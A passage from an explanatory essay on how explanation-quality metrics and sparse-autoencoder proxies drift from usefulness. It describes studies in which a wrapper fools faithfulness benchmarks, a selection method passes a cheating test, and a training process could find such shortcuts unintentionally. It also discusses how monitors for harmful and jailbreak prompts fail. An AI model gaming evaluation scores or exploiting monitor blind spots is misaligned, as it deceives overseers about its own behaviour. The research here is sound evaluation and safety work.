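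An experiment with anaesthesiologists is a possible counterexample. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, Scott Lundberg and colleagues (2018) gave five anaesthesiologists recorded data from operations and asked them to judge the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerously low level of oxygen in the blood. The doctors did better with a system that showed predictions and SHAP explanations than without it. But they never saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions may account for the whole improvement.

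## Why do easily optimised measures drift from usefulness?

The economist Charles Goodhart described Goodhart's law in 1975. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, give the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score for explanations may track usefulness fairly well until researchers start designing explanations to raise it.

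The law does not explain why this happens. At least four mechanisms can cause it, and a fix for one may not address the others.

### A proxy that works only up to a point

Suppose a loan officer reads a list of k features, and one particular feature would settle her decision if she saw it. Let the chance that the list includes this feature be 1 − 0.5ᵏ, so that each extra feature halves the chance of missing it. If finding it is worth 1 and reading costs 0.05 per feature, the net value of the list is

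V(k) = 1 − 0.5ᵏ − 0.05k

| Features shown | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net value | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Sparsity improves at every step from left to right, but net value peaks at four features. A researcher who tested only lists of four to ten features would find that the sparser list was always better, and could honestly report that experiments had validated sparsity. A developer who then minimised the feature count would end up with a one-feature list, whose net value of 0.45 is lower than that of the ten-feature list.

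The best list length also depends on how much time the reader has. The k-th feature adds 0.5ᵏ to the chance of finding the decisive one, so it is worth reading only if 0.5ᵏ exceeds the time penalty for reading it. For a developer with more time, whose penalty is 0.01 per feature, the best list has six features.

The numbers are invented, but the experiment on rationale length found a similar limit. Rationales cut to 10% of the text helped people no more than random words did. An optimiser tends to go to the end of its allowed range, so a validation study should include the extreme values the optimiser will reach.

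### Picking the top scorer favours error

Researchers often compare many explanation methods and recommend the one with the best score. Suppose a method's score is its true usefulness plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. If usefulness has variance 1 and the noise has variance 3, the score has variance 4 and standard deviation 2. The correlation between score and usefulness is then 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5.

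Usefulness accounts for a quarter of the score's variance, so a method's expected usefulness is a quarter of its score. A method that scores 4 has an expected usefulness of 1, and the other 3 points are probably luck. The method has a 12% chance of being less useful than average.

The gap widens as more methods compete. Among 100 such methods, the top score would be about 5.0 on average, but the expected usefulness of that method would be only about 1.25. Someone who could measure usefulness directly would pick a method with a usefulness of about 2.5. Choosing by the proxy still beats choosing at random here, but only because extreme values of the noise are very rare. If the noise were occasionally enormous, the top score could be almost entirely noise.

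Retesting the winner on new cases removes the noise that varies from case to case, but it doesn't help if the metric consistently rewards a particular kind of error, as sparsity seems to. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) took explanations of models trained on 13 real datasets and expressed each feature's effect as a curve. They damaged the curves with random noise and checked whether common metrics ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one.

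The Gini index was right about 36% of the time and entropy about 34%, compared with 50% for guessing, so both usually ranked the damaged explanation above the undamaged one. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that noise inflates some features by chance, which concentrates the weight and makes the explanation look sparser. A developer who generates several explanations and keeps the sparsest would then tend to keep a noisy one. Selbæk and Hammer caution that the metrics might have ranked differently if the attributions had been damaged directly instead of the curves.

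### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Researchers often judge rationales by two scores from ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced. Both depend on the model's confidence in its predicted label:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence with the rationale removed

sufficiency = confidence on the rationale alone − confidence on the full text

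Comprehensiveness is high if the model's prediction depended on the words in the rationale, and sufficiency is high if those words alone were enough to produce it. DeYoung and colleagues defined sufficiency so that lower is better, but here the sign is reversed so that higher is better for both.

Suppose a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review. If its confidence drops to 40% without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.3. If its confidence is 60% on the rationale alone, sufficiency is −0.1.

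In both tests, the model has to process texts with words missing, which look quite different from ordinary texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this difference. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an ordinary text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed, and built a wrapper around the model that responded differently to each:

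- For an ordinary text, it passed on the original model's output.
- For a rationale alone, it reported 100% confidence in the predicted label.
- For a text without its rationale, it reported 0% confidence in that label.

For the film review, a perfect detector would raise comprehensiveness to 0.7 and sufficiency to 0.3. These sum to 1, the highest possible value, because the confidence on the full text cancels out and leaves 100% minus 0%.

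The table shows results for film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the rationale. Attention uses the weights a language model applies when combining words. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the text changes from blank to complete.

| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
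| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

The wrapper changed neither the predictions' F1 score of 92.4 nor the words highlighted in ordinary reviews, so a reader would have seen no difference between an explanation with a sum of 0.07 and one with a sum of 0.80. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored twice as high as the best genuine method did without it.

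On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the average gains were 0.63 in comprehensiveness and 0.20 in sufficiency, and LIME reached the maximum sum of 1.00. On two other datasets, the trick lowered the F1 score by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some ordinary texts as altered.

Hsia and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should be hard to win without real progress, because benchmarks exist to make people compete for higher scores. Their example is the ImageNet competition, where lower error rates required real advances in computer vision. They are answering the objection that gaming the scores this way is cheating and that anyone who read the code would notice. A training process that rewards these scores could also find a similar shortcut without anyone intending it, if it is free to change how the model responds to incomplete texts.

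Keeping the model fixed prevents that shortcut. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a second network to produce attributions for an image classifier that they left unchanged. Its training objective was an insertion score like the one in the fraud audit. They report that the attributions also did well on other metrics, including stability under small changes to the input, and passed a test of whether attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised. Optimising one metric therefore doesn't always worsen scores on the others. These are all computed scores, though, and Møller and colleagues call their method principled on the assumption that the insertion and deletion curves capture something desirable.

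### A score designed to catch cheating

Some systems first choose a rationale, then predict the label from it alone. If a developer trains both parts together, the first part can encode the label in its choice of rationale. For example, it could select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The predictions would be accurate, but a reader would learn nothing about the review from the rationale.

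To detect this, Neil Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a separate model trained on randomly masked texts with their true labels, so it had no chance to learn the code. If EVAL-X, given only the rationales, predicts the labels much less accurately than the original system does, the original system is probably using a code. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at a drop of 10%.

A simple method beat the test. It takes the model's predicted label and selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data, using no other information about how the model reached its prediction. With ten words per review, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the system, so the method passed. With 100 words, EVAL-X reached 92.4%. The test did work on very short rationales, since EVAL-X was right only 61.5% of the time with one word and 77.6% with five.

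Someone with access to EVAL-X could do even better by searching each review for any single word that makes EVAL-X give the desired label. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without access by training four imitations of EVAL-X and letting them vote on the words. This version passed with rationales of 50 words or more.

The words the simple method chooses would look sensible to a reader, because the words typical of positive reviews are mostly praise. But the method picks words that fit the prediction, so when the model wrongly calls a hostile review positive, the method will pick out whatever praise the review contains. A person checking the model would then see evidence supporting its mistakes, which is probably worse than seeing an uninformative comma.

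### One score for several qualities

A score that combines several qualities can also rise while one that the reader needs gets worse. Suppose a benchmark averages faithfulness and brevity, and an explanation scores 0.9 on faithfulness and 0.3 on brevity, for an average of 0.6. A shorter version scores 0.7 on both, so the average rises to 0.7. The shorter version is worse for an auditor who mainly needs faithfulness, but she can't tell that from the average.

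Schuff and colleagues looked for this problem in systems on the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. The system has to answer and, as an explanation, select the sentences that support its answer. Here, one sentence places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another gives the desert's size. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines how well the answer and the selected sentences match those that human annotators marked as correct.

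The study covered ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one with correct answers and randomly chosen sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers rated 25 questions from one system, so every system had five raters. They rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, whether it helped them understand how the system had reached it, and whether they thought the answer was correct. At the end, they rated the system's usability and their mental effort.

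Most of the rank correlations between the computed scores and the human ratings were below 0.5, which fits the earlier studies that Schuff and colleagues review. In a study by Maxime Kayser and colleagues, the best of ten scores for written explanations correlated at 0.29 with human ratings. In another, by Miruna Clinciu and colleagues, the best of eleven correlated at 0.39, although people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated at 0.82 with each other.

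Schuff and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. Four groups emerged:

- The scores for answers, together with people's ratings of whether the answers were correct.
- Most of the scores for supporting sentences, together with joint F1.
- People's ratings of the explanations and of usability, together with three less prominent computed scores.
- The number of sentences and the number of words in the explanation.

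The computed scores were therefore a reasonable guide to whether people thought an answer was correct. But neither joint F1, the score that decided the ranking, nor explanation length was in the same group as any human rating. With only 15 systems, the exact grouping may not be reliable, and different statistical methods disagreed about how many groups there were.

The artificial systems show that joint F1 can fail to track usability. One system gave the correct answers but presented every sentence from all ten articles as its explanation. Its joint F1 was 0.12, compared with 1.00 for a system that gave the correct answers and exactly the right sentences. Yet people gave the long version a usability rating of 0.86 and the exact version 0.83. With five raters each, this gap is too small to show that people preferred the long version, but they clearly didn't see a difference as large as the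 one in joint F1.

Schuff and colleagues also tested whether joint F1 became less informative as developers competed on it, by comparing it with the human ratings over successive twelve-month windows of submissions. The correlations were moderately positive at first, then declined, and some became negative. The researchers take this as support for Goodhart's law.

This is weak support, since ten real systems spread over about three years leave only a few in each window. The correlation could also have fallen without any over-optimisation if the later systems had similar scores, because small differences between them would mean little. The ratings also measured people's opinions, not their decisions.

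### Would a battery of metrics prevent this?

A common reply is that researchers should use many metrics at once, because a method that over-optimises one will probably do badly on another. Schuff and colleagues recommend this too, but advise against averaging the scores. They would rank a system first if no other system beats it on one score without doing worse on another. All systems that meet this condition share first place, and the rest compete for second place in the same way.

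They admit that this ranking is not very informative when there are many scores and few systems, and that a developer can reach first place by excelling on a single score. Both problems appeared when they ranked the 15 systems by human ratings. Eight shared first place, including an artificial one that gave random answers alongside the correct supporting sentences.

A battery of metrics can still catch many of these problems. Comparing explanations with words that people had marked as important would expose the wrapper that inflated the scores for random words, because that comparison never runs the model. Faithfulness correlation would also expose sparsity's tendency to give noisy explanations better scores. This metric checks whether removing features changes the output roughly as much as their attributions imply. In Selbæk and Hammer's test, it scored the intact explanation higher at least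 94% of the time at every noise level.

But when metrics conflict, someone has to decide which to believe. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations by shuffling each feature's effects, so that the effect of a high income might be attached to a low one. Three of their six metrics nearly always gave the intact explanation the better score: faithfulness correlation, a measure of stability, and their own metric, which measures how well the model's predictions can be rebuilt from the explanation. The Gini index, entropy and infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output when the input changes slightly, usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score, so a majority vote would often have ended in a tie.

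### How far do the metrics agree?

The best recent evidence for using a battery of metrics comes from *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods for models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Several faithfulness metrics ranked the methods similarly. Three measures of brevity, including sparsity and entropy, agreed moderately, with rank correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66. The faithfulness metrics infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the other faithfulness metrics, and Saifullah and colleagues consider both unreliable.

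When several metrics agree on a ranking, it is less likely to be due to a quirk of one formula, but the metrics may share a weakness. Many faithfulness metrics rely on running the model on incomplete inputs. If the model behaves oddly on these inputs, it could distort all their scores in the same way, so agreement among these metrics is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent tests.

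How well two metrics agree also depends on the setting. Selbæk and Hammer found a moderate rank correlation of 0.43 between infidelity and their own metric when they compared explanation methods for the same model. They used tabular data and configured infidelity differently, so a developer can't assume that a set of metrics tested on documents will work equally well for loans.

Faithfulness metrics can disagree even when each is measured well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They also cite Azzolin and colleagues (2025), who show that the same explanation can count as faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another.

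Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to differences in what an explanation is supposed to claim. A rationale might claim that the model needed the selected words, or that those words were enough for its prediction. One formula can't test both claims, and averaging two formulas doesn't settle which claim the reader needs. They conclude that the explanation's intended use should determine the metric.

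One example is a loan denial with four factors. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so each gets 2. A notice that gives only the two largest contributions would therefore list late payments and recent enquiries.

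Yet correcting the credit use figure would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If that figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it, like the applicant with the wrong address.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one would leave the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. A battery could include both ranking rules and report that their rankings differ. The bank would still have to decide whether the notice should divide responsibility for the score or help the applicant find errors.

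### What no combination of scores includes

*Unifying VXAI* found hundreds of metrics, but they are less varied than that number suggests. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) calls metrics of this kind "machine-side" because they measure only the relationship between the model and the method that explains it, and sorts them into stability, faithfulness and complexity. None of these three groups accounts for the reader, their actions or the consequences of a mistake.

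Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge this gap in their metric. A method that spread its information over forty features could score well yet be useless to a practitioner. They suggest using the metric alongside measures of complexity, which would flag the forty features but couldn't show how many the practitioner needs. The 2026 fraud audit showed the same limit with people, since the versions with the best deletion, insertion and stability scores were among the least clear.

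In the parental-leave example, the explanation helps the loan officer who knows about the leave, but a colleague who doesn't know would let the decline stand. Every metric in the battery gives the explanation the same score in both cases, because no formula includes what the officers know.

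## Does sparsity mislead researchers who study the inside of language models?

Sparsity can mislead these researchers. A standard method for finding patterns in a language model's internal activity rewards using few features, which can leave a feature with gaps that aren't apparent from its label. These gaps could lead an engineer or auditor to choose the wrong monitor for dangerous requests, misidentify the cause of a fault or misjudge whether a model is safe to release.

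### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called the activity vector. A single number is hard to interpret because several unrelated things may raise it. Many researchers therefore assume that the model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across all the numbers, and that the vector is the sum of the directions for the active concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", where the active concepts might include "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

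A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these concepts in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the activity vector x into a longer list h, with one number for each internal feature: h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which makes those internal features inactive.
2. A decoder multiplies each active internal feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the vector: x̂ = W_D h + b_D. The directions are the columns of W_D.
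3. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make this loss as small as possible: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, and λ‖h‖₁ is an L1 penalty like the one in the LASSO. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of internal features active on a token. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features, which sets L0 directly.

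Researchers expected sparsity to produce understandable internal features because a model probably uses only a few of its many concepts at any moment. If so, the shortest accurate description of its activity at that moment should be a list of those concepts. A short list is also easier to read than thousands of raw numbers.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check against, so researchers optimise sparsity and reconstruction as proxies (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). *SAEBench* describes how an autoencoder could score perfectly on both while its internal features explained nothing. If it had unlimited features, it could reserve one for every possible activity vector and reconstruct everything exactly with an L0 of 1.

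### How an internal feature loses cases

Suppose a model's activity on the word "short" is the sum of two concepts, "starts with S" and "the word short". Each has a strength of 1, and their directions are at right angles. An autoencoder can represent them separately, or it can include the first in its representation of the second.

| On the word "short" | Separate | Folded together |
|---|---|---|
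| "Starts with S" | Active | Inactive |
| "The word short" | Active | Active, and also carries "starts with S" |
| Number active | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41, which is the length of the sum of the two directions. The reconstruction stays exact because "short" always starts with S, so the folded internal feature never adds the S direction where it doesn't belong. Training therefore favours the folded version. But a monitor based on the "starts with S" feature now misses "short", although it still catches "sun" and "salt".

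Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. They first reproduced it with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they were active independently. But when one concept was active only in the presence of another, the feature for the more general concept stopped responding whenever the more specific concept was active. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

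They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind published. First letters suited the test because the correct answer is never in doubt. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to recognise something in the whole activity vector, without first breaking it into internal features.

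One internal feature appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Another feature responded to variants of "short". Its direction pointed only about a fifth as strongly towards "starts with S" as the first feature's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers switched it off, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction beforehand, switching it off had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the language model still represented the first letter and that the autoencoder had captured this information in a different feature.

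Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in sparser and larger ones. None of the autoencoders matched the linear probes at identifying first letters. Internal features in sparser autoencoders tended to be right when active but missed many cases, while those in less sparse ones tended to catch more cases but produce more false positives. The researchers consider their absorption rates conservative because they counted only cases where the main internal feature was completely inactive and a single other feature clearly took its place.

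The same thing could happen to a monitor for explosives, which would matter more to an engineer than first letters do. If one explosive comes up often enough to get its own internal feature, the general feature for explosives might stay inactive when someone asks about that one. The engineer could easily overlook this, because researchers often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and those texts don't include the ones it misses. Running the monitor on a list of known explosives would test for the problem directly.

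### Limiting how many can be active

Absorption can happen even when reconstruction is perfect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied a different problem, which arises when the autoencoder is limited to using fewer internal features than there are active concepts.

Suppose two rare concepts, "doctor" and "hospital", each have a strength of 1, and "hospital" is active in 60% of the texts where "doctor" is. The autoencoder can use only one internal feature at a time, and in these texts it uses the one for "doctor". If that feature's direction contains only "doctor", the squared error is 1 whenever "hospital" is also active, or 0.6 on average. If the direction also contains 0.6 of "hospital", the error is 0.16 when "hospital" is active and 0.36 when it isn't, or 0.24 on average. The mixed direction gives a better reconstruction, although it is a worse detector of "doctor".

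Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with 50 artificial concepts, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. One with an L0 of 5 mixed related concepts and had a reconstruction error of 2.73. When they built an autoencoder with the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5, its error was higher, at 4.88. Papers on new designs usually compare reconstruction at equal sparsity, and that comparison would have led researchers to reject the correct autoencoder.

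Concepts that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a minus sign. An internal feature for French poetry could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering changes a model's behaviour by strengthening an internal feature, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this mixing helps explain why it often works less well than hoped. Strengthening a mixture pushes the model's activity towards combinations that were absent from its training.

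The researchers conclude that L0 has a correct value and that most published autoencoders fall below it. On two small language models, autoencoders with an L0 of about 200 did best at recognising known concepts across more than 100 tests. Published autoencoders often have an L0 below 100. In the artificial data, too high an L0 also mixed concepts, but many internal features stayed correct.

Karvonen and colleagues disagree that one L0 value is best. In their tests, a lower L0 often made internal features easier to interpret, a higher L0 reduced absorption, and 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. The idea of a correct L0 assumes that a language model has a definite set of concepts, which is true of artificial data by design but uncertain for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own results suggest that the same L0 can be too high for some internal features and too low for others. It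 is safer to conclude that an engineer can't judge from reconstruction whether L0 is too low, so she needs to test the monitor on labelled cases.

They also propose a score for choosing L0 without labels, based on how much the internal features' directions overlap. In the artificial data, the score was lowest at the correct L0. On real models, the low point sometimes covered a wide range of L0 values, and they recommend combining the score with other tests.

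### Do better scores mean better results?

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to check whether progress on sparsity and reconstruction carried over to other uses. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. In one test, they exchanged internal features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the language model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. In another, they tried to remove the model's knowledge of biology without damaging its other knowledge.

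Better scores on the usual proxies did not reliably bring better scores on other metrics. The Matryoshka design, which learns concepts at several levels of detail at once, reconstructed activity slightly worse than some rivals at the same sparsity, but it did best on five of the eight metrics, including absorption, in the usual range of L0. A researcher who compared only sparsity and reconstruction would have chosen a rival instead.

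Size had a similar effect. Autoencoders with more internal features reconstructed activity better and got better interpretability scores. But absorption increased substantially with size in every design except Matryoshka, where it increased only slightly. The interpretability score doesn't involve people either. A language model describes an internal feature, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. A high score shows that the description works for a language model, but it may not help an auditor.

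Some of SAEBench's own metrics later turned out to be poor proxies. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them. He checked whether their scores improved as autoencoders were trained and, for the metrics that could run on artificial data with known concepts, whether better autoencoders scored higher. Two failed badly:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse, say, profession with gender. It measures how much of this bias disappears when a researcher switches off the internal features most associated with gender.
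- Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the internal features for one profession harms only the classifier for that profession.

Because Chanin knew the artificial concepts, he could build a perfect autoencoder, but it scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on the bias test. When the test switched off 500 internal features instead of the standard ten, better autoencoders tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). On the profession test, the standard score barely correlated with how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. When that test switched off more features, scores fell as training went on, wrongly suggesting that an untrained autoencoder was better.

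Both tests resemble tasks an engineer might want to do, such as removing gender bias from a classifier, but their failure shows that a realistic task can still be a bad measure of an autoencoder. The audit also weakens the case for the Matryoshka design, because these are two of the five metrics on which it did best. The audit doesn't affect the finding that the design has lower absorption.

The most reliable metric in the audit measured how well a few internal features could identify known concepts across 113 datasets, up from five in the older version of the test. Even the larger version had trouble distinguishing autoencoders of similar design. On several metrics, the best of the same four variants changed each time they were retrained from a different random start.

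### Comparisons with random baselines

Comparisons with placebo explanations showed how little some real explanations helped people choose the better model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) similarly compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they constrained to random values.

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
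|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gaps are very small for a method that is supposed to discover a model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot establish whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful internal features. This is safer than concluding that autoencoders learn nothing. The baselines were only partly random, so their other parts may have picked up real structure, and a metric that can't detect an improvement doesn't show that there was none. But an engineer shouldn't take an interpretability score of 0.90 as a sign that a monitor will work.

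### A test on harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test closer to an engineer's decision. They tried to detect whether a user was asking a chat model for something harmful. Using Gemma 2 9B, they trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

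Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to have an advantage on the new prompts. A detector based on a few meaningful internal features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a linear probe, which uses the whole activity vector.

The results were the opposite. The linear probe had an almost perfect AUROC, above 0.999, on the new prompts. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Detectors based on a single internal feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. Those based on about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

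Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activity instead of the original, its score dropped by only 0.0018 on ordinary test prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. Testing only on ordinary prompts would therefore not have revealed the much larger loss on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which a monitor most needs to catch.

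Smith and colleagues could not tell why the internal features had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may not have learned the right ones. One task is also weak evidence about other tasks. But a parallel study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), covered many datasets and also found no consistent advantage over simple methods. They warned in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that reconstruction may not be a good proxy for performance on practical tasks. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

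Much of the evidence against relying on sparsity comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Chanin, for example, is an author of the absorption study, *Sparse but Wrong*, SAEBench and the audit of SAEBench. Most of the experiments also used small models, with 9 billion parameters or fewer. The papers therefore support each other less than their number suggests, although anyone can check the artificial examples independently.

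### Where sparse autoencoders have helped

The same DeepMind study contains the clearest success. While preparing the prompts, Smith and colleagues looked for internal features that separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They found that only the harmless examples included questions, because all the harmful ones were instructions. A detector trained on these prompts could have learned to recognise questions instead of harm.

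Smith and colleagues cleaned up the formatting differences before training any detectors. This also improved the linear probe's data, so the comparison understates how much the autoencoders contributed. They doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues used simple methods without autoencoders to find similar flaws in datasets.

An internal feature needs to be more reliable for monitoring than for finding faults. An engineer who finds a suspicious feature can check her suspicion against the data, so the feature is useful even if it misses half the cases. A monitor that relies on an absorbed feature could let a dangerous request through without anyone looking at it.

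Another potential advantage of autoencoders is that they don't need labelled examples of what the engineer is looking for. A linear probe for harmful requests, by contrast, needs a collection of harmful requests. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains autoencoders only on safe data, about 206,000 activity vectors for each of six models, so that a detector can flag activity that looks unusual. For one model, the researchers trained several autoencoders because different detection methods worked at different levels of sparsity. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses internal features to recognise machine-written text, another task where an auditor may want to check what a detector relies on.

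*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recommends that engineers who want to use internal features now use them to flag cases for human review, while keeping the ordinary checks on the model's outputs and not letting any automatic action depend directly on the features. In one realistic configuration, for 77% of the features that seemed to match a concept, acting on the feature could have meant acting on noise.

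The audit also found five cases where an internal feature could detect a concept but not change it, or the reverse. An engineer therefore has to test a feature for its intended use, whether that is monitoring the model or steering it. She should repeat the test whenever someone retrains the autoencoder, since a feature with the same label may behave differently.

### Are practical test tasks just more proxies?

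Drawing on this experience, Google DeepMind's team proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and towards "measuring progress with empirical feedback on proxy tasks". It recommended that researchers start with simple methods, such as prompting the model, steering it or training a probe, and develop new ones only when those fail.

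The argument for this is that researchers otherwise cannot tell when they are on the wrong path. For years, papers on autoencoders reported better reconstruction at the same sparsity, and only the comparison with linear probes showed how little these improvements helped with detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders will one day help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds an example from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than complicated methods.

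Critics reply that a test task is also a proxy. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post that broadly supports the proposal, warns that Goodhart's law applies to test tasks too. The two faulty tests in SAEBench show that this concern is realistic, although they were poor measures from the start, not good ones that optimisation had made unreliable.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that researchers must choose between understanding a model and improving a metric. Its author expects work on the metric to displace work on understanding because the metric gives faster and clearer results. The post also criticises methods that describe a model's activity in fluent text, since the text can describe thoughts the model never had. That would be a serious problem for an auditor, but better test tasks could help detect it. For instance, researchers could plant a known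 fault in a model and check the description against it.

A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a different objection, that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and research judged by its results on today's tasks might never produce theories like theirs. This is a reason to fund some research without a test task. It doesn't help an engineer decide whether to trust a particular monitor now, and people could use it to excuse any method that has failed so far.

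The DeepMind team calls its tasks proxies, so the dispute is about whether they are better proxies than sparsity. They are clearly better for choosing a monitor, because the harmful-request test involved the right kind of model, realistic prompts and a low-compute alternative that the autoencoders had to beat, while L0 involves none of these.

Even this test can overstate how useful a monitor is. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would do very well on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In use, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch 99 harmful prompts, so only about one in 100 flagged prompts would be harmful. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many reviewers there are and how much harm a missed request can do, and the AUROC measures neither.

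Test tasks are a weaker guide to whether a model is safe to release, because the model may have faults that nobody has thought to test for. Researchers can plant faults for auditors to find, but success with these may not carry over to faults that arise in training. For this decision, it could be worth trying to understand the model better even before that improves any score. Sparsity doesn't measure that understanding either, since folding "starts with S" into "short" improved sparsity but made the internal features harder to interpret correctly.

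## How can usefulness to a decision-maker be measured, and when will a proxy do?

The direct way to measure usefulness is to compare the decisions people make with and without an explanation. But the difference is hard to interpret on its own. If decisions don't improve, the explanation may be poor, or the task may have left no room for improvement.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman use decision theory, the mathematical study of choices under uncertainty, to measure how useful an explanation is to a decision-maker. They calculate the best result anyone could achieve on a task and compare people's results with it.

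### The task as a decision problem

Suppose a bank's model has declined 100 applications because of a recent change of address, among other things. In 10 of them the change is a clerk's error, and the bank would profit from approving these. The framework describes the loan officer's task in five parts:

- The actions are to approve an application or let the decline stand.
- The state is what she doesn't know when she decides, here whether the change of address is an error.
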